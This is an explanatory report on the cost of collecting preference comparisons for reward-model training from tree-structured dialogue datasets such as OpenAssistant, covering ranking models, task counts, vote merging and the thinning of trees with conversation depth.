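# Annotation cost and the shortage of deep comparisons in tree-structured dialogue data

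## Conversation trees and the comparisons they contain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of what the models write. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between replies and use them to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score that predicts human preference. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher scores.

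Some preference datasets consist of conversation trees. Contributors write several replies to one message, rank them, and continue the conversation from one or more of them, so one opening prompt can yield rankings at several points in a dialogue. A large public example is OpenAssistant Conversations, which volunteers produced on a website in 2023. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) count more than 13,500 contributors and 161,443 messages in the first release, OASST1, in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. The second release, OASST2, runs to November 2023 and has 208,584 messages, according to OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*. Both totals include tens of thousands of "trees" that contain only an opening prompt. The project's training files are smaller. OpenAssistant (2023) lists 10,364 trees with 88,838 messages for OASST1, and the OASST2 files have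 13,854 trees with 135,174 messages.

### Why reward models learn from comparisons

A reward model could in principle learn from marks out of ten. Developers often prefer comparisons, partly because people make them more easily and reliably than they assign scores, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, and partly because the mathematics does not need scores. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that can estimate players' abilities from the results of their games. Write x for the conversation so far, y₁ and y₂ for two replies to it, and r for the reward model's score. The probability that a person prefers y₁ is then

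σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training raises this probability for whichever reply people preferred. The objective only asks the reward model to rank pairs correctly, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, and it requires no absolute labels.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of about 73%, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Adding the same constant to the scores of all replies to a given prompt x doesn't change the predictions, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt.

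This is also why a comparison needs two replies to the same history. If one reply answered a question about chess and the other a question about tax, the rater's verdict could reflect their opinion of the questions as well as the quality of the replies. However, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that comparisons across prompts can improve annotation quality, because they increase the expected difference between the two items a rater compares. This result is theoretical and holds in expectation, for a broad class of assumed preferences. In OpenAssistant's ranking task, raters compared only replies to the same message.

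The shared history for an opening question takes little work to produce, since it is just the question. It takes more work later in a dialogue because, to compare two replies at the second exchange, somebody first has to supply an opening prompt, a first reply and a follow-up.

### The parts of a tree

OpenAssistant's *Data Collection MVP*, a set of slides from shortly before collection began, contains a small example. A prompter asks to learn chess, the assistant starts to explain the game, and the prompter asks for the best move. The three candidate replies are a question about the state of the game, the bare move "e4", and an answer that begins "It depends".

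These messages belong to a *conversation tree*, a set of messages that starts from one prompt and branches wherever a message has more than one reply. The prompter and the assistant alternate, and volunteers could play either role. A message's *level* is its distance from the opening prompt, which is at level 0. Assistant replies are at odd levels, and the prompter's follow-ups are at even levels. A *turn* is one assistant reply, counted from the start, so turn 1 is level 1, turn 2 is level 3 and turn 3 is level 5. The three chess replies are at level 3, so they belong to turn 2.

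A reply's *history* is all the messages that come before it. *Sibling replies* are different replies to the same message, so they share a history. A *ranked set* is a group of siblings and the order in which people placed them. OpenAssistant's *Data Schemas* represents a ranked set as one thread, meaning a single path of messages down from the prompt, followed by the replies in order of decreasing preference.

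A *comparison* is a pair of replies labeled to show which is better. A ranked set of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so two replies give one, the three chess answers give three, and four replies give six. Kilcher and colleagues trained their reward models on pairs they derived from rankings in this way.

Rankers often disagree, so OpenAssistant collected several independent rankings of each set of replies and merged them with "ranked pairs", a voting method devised by Nicolaus Tideman. The method counts how many voters put each reply above each other reply. It then accepts these pairwise results one at a time, starting with the strongest, and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. Suppose two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three put A and B above C, and two of the three put A above B, so the merged order is A, B, C. The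 released files give the best reply rank 0. They don't record margins in the ranks, so A's two-to-one win over B looks the same as B's unanimous win over C.

A *usable comparison* survives moderation, has a clear winner and can serve to train or test a reward model. If moderators delete one of two siblings, the pair is lost, even though people wrote and perhaps ranked both. Ties aren't usable either, and Kilcher and colleagues measured their reward models' accuracy only on pairs of replies with different ranks. Other projects apply their own filters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of paired replies from language models, drops a sample if even one annotator marks neither response as valid.

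### How OpenAssistant volunteers built a tree

OpenAssistant asked volunteers to complete individual tasks rather than whole conversations, and they could stop after any task. They either chose a type of task on the website or were given one at random, weighted by what the project needed at the time.

A tree began when a volunteer wrote a prompt. Kilcher and colleagues describe writing prompts as a particularly popular task, and prompts arrived faster than the project could continue them, so a lottery selected which ones to use. Several other volunteers then checked each selected prompt for spam and unsuitable content before anyone replied to it, because the entire tree would depend on it.

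Next, volunteers playing the assistant read the conversation so far and wrote a reply, often after outside research. Many reported enjoying this task most, but it was also the laborious one, so the website awarded more points for it. People wrote nearly all of these replies, and only 8,576 of the messages in OASST1, about 5%, are synthetic.

Replying as the prompter was easier because the project set no strict quality standard for follow-ups. It aimed for variety, so a volunteer could ask for clarification, change the original request, ask a further question or take the conversation in a new direction.

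Meanwhile, other volunteers labelled messages. They read each message with the thread above it, said whether it was spam, flagged problems such as hate speech or personal information, and could rate it on five-point scales for qualities such as creativity and politeness. These labels helped the project filter out bad material, but each applies to a single message and does not show which of two siblings is better.

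Volunteers ranked replies in a separate task. Each volunteer saw a conversation up to some message, with two or more assistant replies to it, and dragged the replies into order of preference. Under the project's guidelines, rankers were to read every reply, put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, and disregard length. They were to place a reply that admits ignorance below a correct reply and above a wrong one. Even the top-ranked reply could be a poor answer, and rankers could mark all the replies as factually incorrect.

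Kilcher and colleagues say they split the work into single steps mainly because volunteers drift away. A volunteer who quits after one task has still left a finished message, label or ranking, while a long dialogue abandoned halfway may be of little use. Single steps also let the project advance many trees in parallel and direct people to whatever was in short supply. But deeper tasks require more reading, because someone who takes on a level-3 task has usually played no part in the earlier conversation and has to read it first.

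A reply's rank did not have to determine whether the conversation continued from it. OpenAssistant's settings called for one follow-up to each assistant reply, whatever its rank. The project's *Get Message Tree State* also lists growing and ranking as separate states, so it seems that a tree could grow first and be ranked afterwards.

### A tree of nine messages

Kilcher and colleagues set a target of nine messages per tree, with at most two replies to any message and one follow-up to each assistant reply. These settings varied during the project, and a nine-message tree could take more than one shape. The most regular shape has one prompt, two replies, one follow-up to each reply, and two replies to each follow-up.

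| Level | Turn | Role | Messages | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Prompter | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1 | Assistant | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | – | Prompter | 2 | – |
| 3 | 2 | Assistant | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | | 9 | 3 |

Nine is a realistic size. Dividing messages by trees in the training files gives an average of 8.6 for OASST1 and 9.8 for OASST2.

The two first replies are A and B. A follow-up to A has two replies, A1 and A2, and a different follow-up to B has two replies, B1 and B2. Volunteers can rank A against B, A1 against A2, and B1 against B2, which gives one comparison at turn 1 and two at turn 2.

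The four replies at turn 2 form six pairs, but only two of those pairs compare replies to the same message. The other four pair a reply from one branch with a reply from the other. A1 and B1, for example, have different histories, so a rater who preferred A1 might just like the conversation that A started. Branching early therefore produces more replies at the next turn but splits them across separate histories, and each history needs at least two replies to yield a comparison.

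### Three ways to collect preferences over several turns

The nine-message tree is an example of *fully branching collection*, in which every sibling reply gets a continuation until the tree reaches its limit. Software can build such trees without human writers. In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026), one language model plays a health coach and another plays the client. Their dialogue doesn't branch until a chosen coach turn, when the coach model produces several candidate utterances and the client model produces several responses to each. The branching repeats until each path ends or reaches a maximum depth. The branching point varies, so there are sibling replies to compare at both early and late turns.

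*Single-path collection* also compares replies at every turn but continues only one of them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the procedure at the AI company Anthropic. A crowdworker talks to a model, sees two possible responses at each of the model's turns, and picks one to continue from. Crowdworkers normally pick the more helpful and honest response, but in red-teaming, where the aim is to draw out bad behaviour, they pick the more harmful one. The rejected response stays in the data as the other half of its pair. Nine messages arranged this way also contain three comparisons, but there is one at each of turns 1, 2 and 3, whereas the fully branching tree had one at turn 1 and two at turn 2.

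A *final-turn pair* is two candidate replies, compared once, to the last user message of a fixed history. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected such pairs by taking existing multi-turn conversations, having language models write new versions of the intermediate assistant turns, and asking three to five independent annotators to judge only the last assistant turn. A comparison at turn 2 then involves five messages (a history of three and two candidates), and annotators don't rank replies at turn 1.

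Projects can mix these designs. For *InterMT* (2025), a dataset involving models that handle both images and text, software first generated candidate trees of questions and answers. Human annotators then assessed both single turns and whole conversations, pruned the trees and kept the branches they preferred. The final trees are at least five levels deep, but annotators reached that depth by selecting from generated material rather than writing it themselves.

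Annotation cost depends a good deal on who writes the replies. People wrote most of the replies in OpenAssistant, while Anthropic's crowdworkers and the HelpSteer3 annotators judged model-written replies. If a comparison in an OpenAssistant tree takes more labour than a final-turn pair, some of the difference comes from writing the replies and would remain even if the tree branched only at the last turn.

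## What it costs to rank several replies to one message

The cost of a ranked set includes writing, reviewing, reading and ranking the replies. These costs depend differently on K, the number of sibling replies, and on M, the number of people who rank them.

Each extra reply has to be written and reviewed, so that work grows with K, the number of replies, but not with M, the number of rankers. Reading grows with both, so three rankers who each read four replies do twelve readings. Each ranker also reads the history once, however many replies follow it. Histories vary a good deal in length. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows users' requests. Prompts in its "chat" category averaged 386 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 89 for open questions.

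The effort of ranking replies grows slightly faster than the number of replies. One method is to insert them into a list one at a time, comparing each new reply with the middle one, then with the middle of the half it belongs in, and so on until its place is found. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this method to rank short segments of an agent's behaviour. Ranking four items this way takes at most 5 judgements and ranking nine takes at most 21, whereas judging every pair separately would take 6 and 36. A volunteer who drags replies into place on a screen probably does something similar without thinking about it.

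If every message gets R reviews, one prompt with K replies costs

(K + 1)(1 + R) + M tasks.

With OpenAssistant's three reviews per message and three rankings, a message with K ranked replies takes 4K + 7 tasks. Each extra reply adds four tasks, one to write it and three to review it. Tasks differ in length. The website always asked reviewers for the full set of labels on assistant replies, but only a tenth of the time on the prompter's follow-ups.

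### Forty-five tasks for three comparisons

The example tree has nine messages, including three pairs of sibling replies. With the settings that Kilcher and colleagues published, it requires the following annotation work.

| Work | Calculation | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 9 messages | 9 |
| Reviewing | 9 messages × 3 reviews | 27 |
| Ranking | 3 sets × 3 rankings | 9 |
| Total | | 45 |

After the project merges the rankings, these 45 tasks yield three comparisons, or 15 tasks per comparison. Only a fifth of the tasks are rankings and three fifths are reviews, so collecting one ranking per set instead of three would still take 39 tasks.

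The totals for the whole project suggest a higher figure. Volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, and OASST1 has 10,968 complete trees, which is about 57 tasks per tree. This is an upper estimate because it includes all the work that went into unfinished trees. The dataset includes 52,159 prompts that never received a reply, each of which took one writing task. Other incomplete trees contain about 17,000 messages.

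A rough reconstruction brings the two figures closer together. The complete trees contain 92,365 messages. At four tasks per message and nine rankings per tree, they would have needed about 468,000 tasks, or 43 per tree. The unanswered prompts add 52,000 tasks, and the messages in other incomplete trees add as many as 68,000 if they all got their three reviews. About 37,000 tasks remain unaccounted for, which could include rankings in unfinished trees and work on messages that moderators deleted. The project changed its settings along the way, so the fit may be partly luck. Still, a figure in the forties looks more realistic than 57 tasks per tree.

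Only part of this work served the comparisons. The same 45 tasks produced nine moderated messages, which a language model can learn from directly. Kilcher and colleagues trained one of their models only on the top-ranked threads, and they also used rankings for quality control and spam filtering. A project that wanted the messages anyway would need far fewer than 15 extra tasks for each comparison.

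### Whether extra replies are wasteful

The task counts suggest that, at least for a single prompt, it is not wasteful to have people write four replies to it instead of answering a new one.

| Replies (K) | Tasks | Pairs | Maximum bits in one ranking | Pairs with no reply in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 23 | 6 | 4.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 43 | 36 | 18.5 | 4 |

Going from two replies to four adds eight tasks and five pairs, so the number of tasks per pair falls from 15 to just under 4. However, the six comparisons are not independent, because a ranker who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C. Six independent comparisons would have 64 possible combinations of results, while four replies can be ranked in only 24 orders.

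Information theory measures this overlap in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A ranking of K replies without ties is one of K! possible orders, so it contains at most log₂(K!) bits. This is 4.6 bits for four replies and 18.5 for nine. Nine replies form 36 pairs, so by this measure roughly half of the pairwise verdicts are redundant, even if the ranker never makes a mistake.

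A single mistake by a ranker can make several pairs wrong. If a ranker wrongly decides that the best of four replies contains a factual error and puts it last, three of the six pairs from that ranking will be wrong.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) avoids this double counting by treating the whole ranking as a single observation. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks the best reply from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If the four replies have scores r₁ to r₄, the probability of ranking them in that order is

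[e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + e^r₃ + e^r₄)] × [e^r₂ / (e^r₂ + e^r₃ + e^r₄)] × [e^r₃ / (e^r₃ + e^r₄)].

The formula has three factors, one for each choice the ranker makes. The last reply needs no choice because it is the only one left. With two replies, the formula has one factor and reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Theoretical results under this model also suggest that the benefit of a longer ranking grows in proportion to its length, not to the number of pairs it contains. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) considers a learner that looks for a nearly best item by asking people about small groups of items. If people rank the top m items in a group instead of naming only the winner, the learner needs about 1/m as many questions. When people name only the winner, larger groups don't help. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) proves a minimum number of questions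 for ranking all the items that doesn't depend on group size. These are worst-case results, but they suggest that having someone read nine replies and record only the favourite is a poor use of time.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses a more conservative count. Under the Plackett–Luce model, comparisons from one ranking are independent if they share no reply. A ranking of four replies therefore gives two independent comparisons, such as A against B and C against D, and a ranking of nine gives four. Even this count assumes that the ranker's errors on different replies are unrelated, which may not be true if the ranker is tired or careless.

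By this count, an independent comparison takes 15 tasks with two replies, 11.5 with four and 10.8 with nine. Most of the reduction comes from going from two replies to four. The reduction is larger when measured per bit, with 15, 5 and 2.3 tasks respectively. By either measure, adding sibling replies is not a wasteful way to get comparisons.

Collecting extra replies to one prompt uses effort that could have gone to other prompts. With 345 tasks, a project can collect two replies to each of 23 prompts or four replies to each of 15. The four-reply design gives 90 pairs instead of 23, or 30 independent comparisons by the conservative count, but it covers about a third fewer prompts. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* handles a similar trade-off by limiting the judgements spent on each list and then starting new lists, so that its budget covers more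 varied material.

Pairs can still be a good format for training, even though their number overstates how much feedback people gave. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) summarises work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who show that longer rankings can in theory improve sample efficiency under the Plackett–Luce model. They also find that splitting the same rankings into pairs takes less computation and performs better in practice. The paper also discusses a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that Plackett–Luce is less fragile than Bradley–Terry when preferences are nearly certain.

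### How OpenAI ranked four to nine replies

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI to produce data for InstructGPT and evaluate it. To collect comparisons faster, it had them rank four to nine model-written responses to each prompt. The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, so the rankings produced about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, including ties.

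Before ranking the responses, the contractors scored each one separately from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. OpenAI lists eleven such questions, though it changed them over time. A contractor with nine responses could give nine scores and as many as 99 yes-or-no answers before ranking anything, so the ranking itself was probably a small part of the job.

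OpenAI's interface encouraged contractors to mark responses of similar quality as ties. Ties save contractors from arbitrary choices, but they reduce the number of usable comparisons. If two of four responses tie, five of the six pairs still have a winner.

When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, fitting its training examples too closely and predicting new ones worse. With nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so it would be used in eight separate training updates.

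The remedy was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together and average their losses, where a loss is a measure of how badly the model predicted a preference. With y_w for the preferred reply in a pair and y_l for the other, the loss for one prompt x is

−[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] × the sum over all pairs of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

OpenAI reports much better accuracy on held-out data after this change. The change also saves computation, because the reward model processes each response only once and reuses the score in every pair.

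Lambert also points out that the averaging keeps prompts with more replies from contributing more to training just because they generate more pairs. A prompt with nine replies makes one grouped update, as does a prompt with four. The 36 pairs from nine replies give a better estimate of how those replies compare, but they don't count as 36 separate examples. Kilcher and colleagues used the same averaged loss for OpenAssistant's reward models.

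### Merging rankings that disagree

OpenAI's training contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the verdict depended partly on who was judging. To reduce the influence of individual rankers, OpenAssistant combined three rankings of each set of replies using the ranked pairs voting method.

With two replies, merging is just a majority vote, and three rankers who each choose a side can't tie. The method matters when there are at least three replies, because majorities can then contradict one another. Suppose seven people rank replies A, B and C:

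- three rank them A, B, C
- two rank them B, C, A
- two rank them C, A, B

Five of the seven rankings put A above B, and five put B above C, but four put C above A. These majorities form a cycle, so no order can satisfy all of them. Ranked pairs accepts the two 5–2 results first, then rejects C's 4–3 win over A because it would complete the cycle. The method returns A, B, C.

When three people strictly rank three replies, their preferences can form a circle in which one majority prefers A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. Every majority in the circle must then be 2–1, so the merging method has no weakest result to drop, and the merged order depends on how the software breaks ties. More rankers would make such ties less common.

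A simple model gives an estimate of how much the repeated rankings improve accuracy. Assume that each pair of replies has a correct answer and that each ranker finds it independently with probability p. Two rankers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². OpenAI's 72.6% agreement would imply that p is about 0.84. The majority of three such rankers would be right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 93%, so the error rate would fall from 16% with one ranker to 7% with three.

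This is probably optimistic. Rankers can share a bias, for example towards long replies, and the majority verdict then repeats it. They can also have different preferences, in which case the majority verdict records the more popular preference and the minority isn't mistaken.

Repeating a ranking adds little work when people also write and review the replies. For a prompt with two replies, going from one ranking to three raises the total from 13 tasks to 15. If people didn't have to write or review the replies, the same change would triple their work, and the project might do better to collect one ranking for each of three different pairs.

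### How the cost multiplies over several turns

Fully branching collection multiplies the number of ranked sets by K at each turn, so turn t has K^(t − 1) sets. Single-path collection needs only one set per turn.

| Turn | Fully branching, K = 2 | Fully branching, K = 4 | Single path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 64 | 1 |
| 5 | 16 | 256 | 1 |
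| Total sets | 31 | 341 | 5 |

At OpenAssistant's settings, collecting and ranking two replies to a prompter's message takes 15 tasks, and four replies take 23, including the tasks for the prompter's message itself. A five-turn tree that continues every reply until the last turn would therefore take 465 tasks with two replies per prompter message and 7,843 with four. Continuing only one reply per turn would take 75 or 115. The full two-reply tree would have 93 messages, about ten times OpenAssistant's target of nine.

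If volunteers finish the two-reply tree, branching takes fewer tasks per ranked set at turn 5 than a single path does. The tree's 465 tasks yield 16 sets, or about 29 tasks each, while a single path takes 75 tasks to yield one. The tree needs fewer per set because its late turns share their early messages. But all 16 sets start from the same prompt, and volunteers must build much of the tree before the project gets any of them. With 450 tasks, single-path collection could finish six conversations on six different subjects.

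### Measured time, pay and agreement

Published times for comparing two replies range from a few seconds to several minutes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 10 seconds to 5 minutes per preference pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Its team of fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week.

Longer replies to harder questions take more time to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) found that annotators took an average of 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to choose between two long model-written answers. When annotators also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked the reasons, the average rose by only 9%, to 455 seconds, so they evidently spent most of their time reading the answers and thinking about them.

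This favours rankings over separate pairs, because a ranker can reuse each reading in several comparisons. Machine translation researchers collected rankings long before InstructGPT. Lopez (2012) describes a workshop whose assessors ranked up to five translations of a sentence, with ties allowed. Five translations form ten pairs, so separate comparisons would take twenty readings instead of five.

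If reading took nearly all of the seven minutes per pair that CH-Wang and colleagues measured, ranking four such answers might take 14 minutes, while six separate comparisons would take 42. These are rough estimates, because someone who judged all six pairs in a row would remember the answers and speed up, and someone ranking four might need to reread them. CH-Wang and colleagues timed only pairs, as did *Skywork-Reward-V2*, so neither can confirm the saving.

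Expert judgement costs more per minute. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to assess legal work by a language model. The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to choose between two outputs and 4.73 minutes to score one output with a detailed rubric. Yang and colleagues value each lawyer's time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on how they recruited the lawyer. At these rates a median comparison is worth about $4 or $32, though many of the lawyers at the higher rate worked for free.

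The lawyers judged three outputs per task as three separate pairs, so they saw each output twice, and a single ranking of all three might have been faster. But two minutes is not long to compare a pair of legal documents, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have relied on shortcuts such as favouring the longer output. In a follow-up test that reversed which output was longer, the researchers estimated that length was associated with about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better output.

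Agreement between annotators varies less than the time they take. In *JudgmentBench*, individual lawyers matched the majority of their colleagues 66.2% of the time, although they generally saw different versions of the outputs. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement among annotators who could declare a tie, and compares this with a range of 60% to 75%. OpenAI's contractors, who ranked four to nine responses, agreed 72.6% of the time, which is within that range and close to the 73% that OpenAI cites for researchers in an earlier summarization project. That project trained its reward model on comparisons of two outputs. These figures show no obvious sign that longer rankings make people less consistent, but the tasks differ too much to rule it out.

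### When a model writes the replies

Most current projects have language models write the replies, which removes the largest reason to keep K small. Suppose a person writes the prompt, three people review it, a model generates the replies, and three people rank them without a separate review. This takes seven human tasks whether there are two replies or nine, though the ranking tasks get longer with more replies. Computing costs also rise with the number of replies, but CH-Wang and colleagues found the time and money they spent on model calls negligible compared with human annotation.

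On the same assumptions, the nine-message tree would need 21 human tasks instead of 45: three prompter messages to write, nine reviews of them, and nine rankings. For InstructGPT, contractors didn't have to write most of the prompts either, because about 80% of those used for its reward model came from OpenAI's customers. This may partly explain why OpenAI collected up to nine replies per prompt while OpenAssistant set a maximum of two.

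Comparisons of model-written replies may also be more useful. Reward models have to score what language models write, but OpenAssistant's learned from rankings of human-written messages. Kilcher and colleagues report that their final training step did not bring the uniform improvements that OpenAI had seen with InstructGPT. They suspect that ranking human-written rather than model-written messages explains at least part of the gap, and they planned to rank their own models' replies to test this. If they are right, OpenAssistant's comparisons took more work to collect and were less useful, at least for training reward models.

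Some projects also use models as judges. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid crowdworkers £9 an hour to label comments on TikTok for hate speech, which came to about 8.3 cents per label. GPT-5.2 did the same job for about 0.1 cents per label. Labeling a short comment is a much smaller task than ranking long replies, so these prices don't carry over directly. For preferences between replies, *TaP* finds that models agree with human annotators about 80% to 90% of the time.

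However, adding cheap pairs does not always improve a model much. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller starting set hardly improved its reward model. CH-Wang and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. They had a model rewrite the passages that annotators disliked, one at a time, and trained on each step as a pair. In human evaluations, the model trained on all 1,303 pairs scored 1634 on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. The model trained on a sample of 277 pairs scored 1620, a difference well within the margin of error.

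## Why trees thin out with depth

After the first few turns, collected trees tend to have fewer comparisons at each turn than at the one before. *Depth attrition* is the fall in the number of conversations, messages or ranked sets from one turn to the next. If volunteers gave every message two replies and continued every reply, the number of comparisons would instead grow with each turn.

*Designed attrition* comes from limits that a project sets, such as a maximum number of turns or messages. *Undesigned attrition* occurs during collection, when contributors leave, users have nothing more to ask, moderators delete messages, or nobody wants to write the next reply. The two need different remedies. A project whose software stops every tree at nine messages can raise the limit, but that won't help if the contributors have left.

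### The settings that shaped OpenAssistant's trees

Kilcher and colleagues list the settings OpenAssistant's software was using when they wrote their paper. Five of them affect the shape of a tree.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Maximum depth | 5 |
| Maximum replies to any message | 2 |
| Follow-ups to each assistant reply | 1 |
| Target size of a tree | 9 messages |
| Number of replies below which a message gets preference | 2 |

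The paper doesn't specify whether a depth of 5 counts the opening prompt as 0 or 1. OpenAssistant numbered its levels from 0, so the last permitted message is at level 5 and a conversation can have up to three assistant turns. If the count started at 1, the longest conversations would end at level 4 with a question from the prompter that nobody could answer, which would be odd for a dataset of assistant replies.

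A tree that used every available place would have 1, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 8 messages at levels 0 to 5. That is 21 messages and seven pairs, four of them at turn 3. But a tree stops growing when it reaches the target of nine messages, which is exactly the size of a full tree with two turns (1 + 2 + 2 + 4). If volunteers fill the early levels first, the tree reaches this target before anyone writes a message at level 4, so the depth limit has no effect.

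Under the last setting in the table, the software preferred messages with fewer than two replies when it handed out reply tasks. Taken literally, this covers every message that could still accept a reply, because the maximum was two. But the setting's name refers to "lonely children", which suggests the software looked for messages with exactly one reply. A related setting of 0.75 is probably the chance that it applied this preference. If both readings are right, volunteers would usually complete an existing pair before giving a newer message its first reply.

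The settings varied during collection, so these values don't describe the whole dataset. OpenAssistant's documented interface for looking up a tree's state returns a target size, a maximum depth and a maximum number of replies for each tree, so two trees in the same file may have had different limits. The published numbers also suggest that the settings changed. One setting stopped the software from requesting new opening prompts in a language once more than 1,000 were waiting. With 35 languages, that would allow about 35,000 waiting prompts, but OASST1 has 52,159.

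### Two ways to grow nine messages

If volunteers grow a tree breadth-first, filling each level before starting the next, they reach nine messages at the end of turn 2.

They could instead grow the tree along one path, following up on only one reply at each turn. The same nine messages would then cover three turns.

| | Breadth-first | One path |
|---|---|---|
| Messages at levels 0 to 5 | 1, 2, 2, 4, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 |
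| Pairs at turn 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairs at turn 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Pairs at turn 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total pairs | 3 | 3 |

The totals match because each pair needs one prompter's message and two replies to it. If every prompter's message in a tree has both replies, the tree contains one pair for every three messages, whatever its shape. Growing the tree along one path moves a comparison from turn 2 to turn 3 without adding any.

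The two trees also take nearly the same amount of work. Each takes 45 tasks at OpenAssistant's settings. An annotator who ranked all three pairs would read 15 messages in the single-path tree and 13 in the other, because the history is longer at turn 3.

A tree needs at least nine messages to have a pair of replies at all three turns. OpenAssistant's target was therefore large enough for a comparison at every permitted turn, but only if volunteers left one reply at each turn without a follow-up. However, the system was configured to request a follow-up to every assistant reply.

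A deep tree can also contain very few comparisons. Suppose the prompt has two replies, A and B, and each gets a follow-up question with only one reply. The conversation under A then continues with another question and another single reply. This tree has nine messages and its longest conversation reaches turn 3, but it gives a reward model only one comparison, between A and B at turn 1. Preferring messages with one reply is a sensible precaution against such trees, even if it makes the typical tree wider.

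### Volunteers leave and trees stall

OpenAssistant's organisers expected enthusiasm to fade. LAION, which hosted the project's website, listed among the project's principles the need to release a first version "while we still have momentum".

The two releases show how much the pace dropped. OASST1 covers the 86 days from 16 January to 12 April 2023, and OASST2 adds the 207 days to 5 November.

| Average per day | To 12 April | After 12 April |
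|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,877 | 228 |
| Opening prompts | 773 | 20 |
| Replies and follow-ups | 1,104 | 208 |

These are net figures from the totals of the two releases, and they include a small number of synthetic messages. Total output fell by about seven eighths. Opening prompts fell much further than replies, from 41% of new messages to 9%, so the remaining volunteers mostly continued existing conversations. The limit on waiting prompts may explain some of this shift, since it removes the easiest task once enough prompts are waiting. Trees don't have to become shallower as volunteers leave, provided the software directs those who remain to unfinished trees.

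OpenAssistant also limited how many trees could grow at once. Under the published setting, the project was meant to accept no new prompts while 100 trees were active. Such a limit makes volunteers finish existing trees before starting new ones. Without it, 900 messages could end up as 900 prompts with no replies instead of 100 complete trees of nine messages each. OASST2 has 3,102 trees that were still growing, so the project must have raised the limit or applied it to each language separately.

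Those trees will stay unfinished because the project has shut down. Willison, in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, summarises a video of 24 October 2023 in which Yannic Kilcher, the project's founder, announced the closure. Kilcher said that other teams had used the dataset, but that the project could no longer justify the effort of running its infrastructure and moderation teams. Neither reason concerns the individual trees, which might well have reached their targets with a few more months of work.

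Other trees stalled because volunteers could skip tasks, and the software halted a tree when more than 25 of them skipped replying to the same message. This kept volunteers from repeatedly seeing a question nobody could answer, but it stopped the entire tree, so one obscure question at level 2 could end a productive conversation in another branch. Every follow-up adds another message that volunteers might skip.

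People who use a chatbot for their own purposes often stop when they have their answer, so a good first reply may end the conversation sooner than a bad one. OpenAssistant largely avoided this common kind of attrition because its follow-ups came from volunteers whose task was to write them. The guidelines told them to build on the topic and ask a sensible question, whether or not they wanted to know more. This keeps trees growing, but a real user might never have asked some of the later questions.

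### How quickly conversations disappear

A short formula gives the effect of these losses when a project continues only one reply per turn. Suppose N conversations start, and a share c₁ of them continue from turn 1 to turn 2, a share c₂ from turn 2 to turn 3, and so on. The expected number that reach turn t is

N × c₁ × c₂ × … × c₍ₜ₋₁₎.

If 70% of conversations continue at each step, then out of 1,000 started, 700 reach turn 2, 490 reach turn 3, and 168 reach turn 6. Getting 100 conversations to turn 6 would take about 595 starts.

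Because the rates multiply, raising any one of them from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the number of conversations that reach turn 6 from 168 to 216. Improving an early step is still worth more, since it also adds conversations at every turn between that step and turn 6.

The same formula covers a depth limit set by the designer, which makes the rate zero at that depth. With a maximum of three turns, c₃ is zero, so nothing reaches turn 4 even if volunteers are eager to continue.

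A constant rate is a simplification because some conversations are much more likely to continue than others. Suppose half of the 1,000 conversations are programming sessions that continue 90% of the time, and the other half are quick factual questions that continue 50% of the time. The average rate at the first step is still 70%.

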